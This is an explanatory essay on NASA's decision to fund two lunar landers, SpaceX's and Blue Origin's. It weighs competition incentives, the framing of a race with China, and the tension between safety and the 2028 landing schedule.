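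On these invented odds, NASA would be paying $3.4 billion to raise the chance of a landing in 2028 by 19 percentage points. On timing alone, that is justified only if a landing in 2028 is worth about $18 billion more than a later one. Having a rival also lets NASA threaten to give the next mission to the other company, which it has never been able to do with Boeing over the Space Launch System.

The threat works only if the company that comes second stays in business. NASA intends to have SpaceX deliver a Japanese-built rover to the Moon no earlier than fiscal year 2032 and Blue Origin deliver a habitat no earlier than 2033. Giving both companies work means that each loses less by coming second. That protects competition over the longer run but weakens the incentive to hurry now, as a smaller gap between prizes does in a tournament.

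### What a race with China rewards

Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, describes the programme as a "new space race" with China, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. He wants the agency to recover the pace of the nine months between Apollo 7 and Apollo 11. Describing it as a race is appealing because a foreign rival gives Congress a reason to pay and gives engineers a deadline that NASA does not set.

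The objection is that a race rewards arriving first, but not building a lander that can fly cheaply many times or stopping when a test goes badly. A safety problem is hard to see from outside, while a missed date is obvious to everyone, so a manager under pressure has the same reason to neglect safety as Hana has to skip checking her valves. Support can also fade once a win looks likely, as it did for Apollo.

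Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in 'New Space Race'* (2026) reports Isaacman's statements that NASA will not compromise on safety and that this will not be "a repeat of flags and footprints". Parts of the plan support him. NASA is adding a docking test close to Earth before it sends a crew to the surface, and both companies have to land without a crew first. The first moonwalkers will wear a lighter, simpler suit than the one Axiom Space is developing for longer stays, which NASA says reduces risk and saves time.

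Creech's charts show the uncrewed landings as late as the first quarter of 2028, and the first crewed landing is due early that year. If an uncrewed lander reveals a serious fault, NASA may have only weeks to choose between fixing it, switching companies and missing the date. A second lander makes it easier for NASA to be cautious, because it can ground one without abandoning the landing, but only if the second is ready by then.

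Lasting use depends on future funding. The rover and habitat deliveries are intended for the 2030s, and future Congresses will decide whether to pay for them after the race is over. If NASA wants the companies to design for those years, it could tie part of their payment to a lander's later flights, so that a company earns less for a vehicle that can land only once than for one that still works in 2033.
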